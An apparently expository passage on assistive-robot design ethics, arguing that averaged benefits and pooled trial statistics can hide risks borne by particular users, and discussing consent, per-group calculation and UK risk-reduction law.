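Even if the numbers are right, a change that is good on average can leave someone worse off. When the robot keeps quiet until three, Tom gains sleep and Ruth bears the risk of spoiled food. If his benefit is worth two units a day and her expected loss is one, the total is positive, but Ruth is worse off every day. She may not have agreed to the change, and because she forgets things, she may not remember that it happened.

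The same problem arises with groups of people. Suppose a maker completes 3,000 trials without a fault, which suggests a fault rate of no more than one in 1,000. If only 30 of those trials involved people with a tremor, the rate for them could still be as high as one in ten. By testing more people without a tremor, the maker would improve the overall figure but learn little about the rate for people who have one.

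Makers can partly answer this objection by calculating separately for each group and counting only gains to the people who bear the risk. They can also set a maximum risk for any individual, ask for that person's agreement, and provide an easy way to return to the earlier behaviour. Menon and Holthaus explain that UK law requires makers to reduce the risks from assistive robots as far as is reasonably practicable. A favourable average wouldn't meet that requirement. If a cheap lock would prevent double doses, a maker could hardly justify leaving it out by pointing out that the average user still benefits.

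The same objection applies to fixed behaviour. If a maker keeps the five o'clock announcement because it works for most people, those who ignore it bear the risk, and they may never have agreed to that either.
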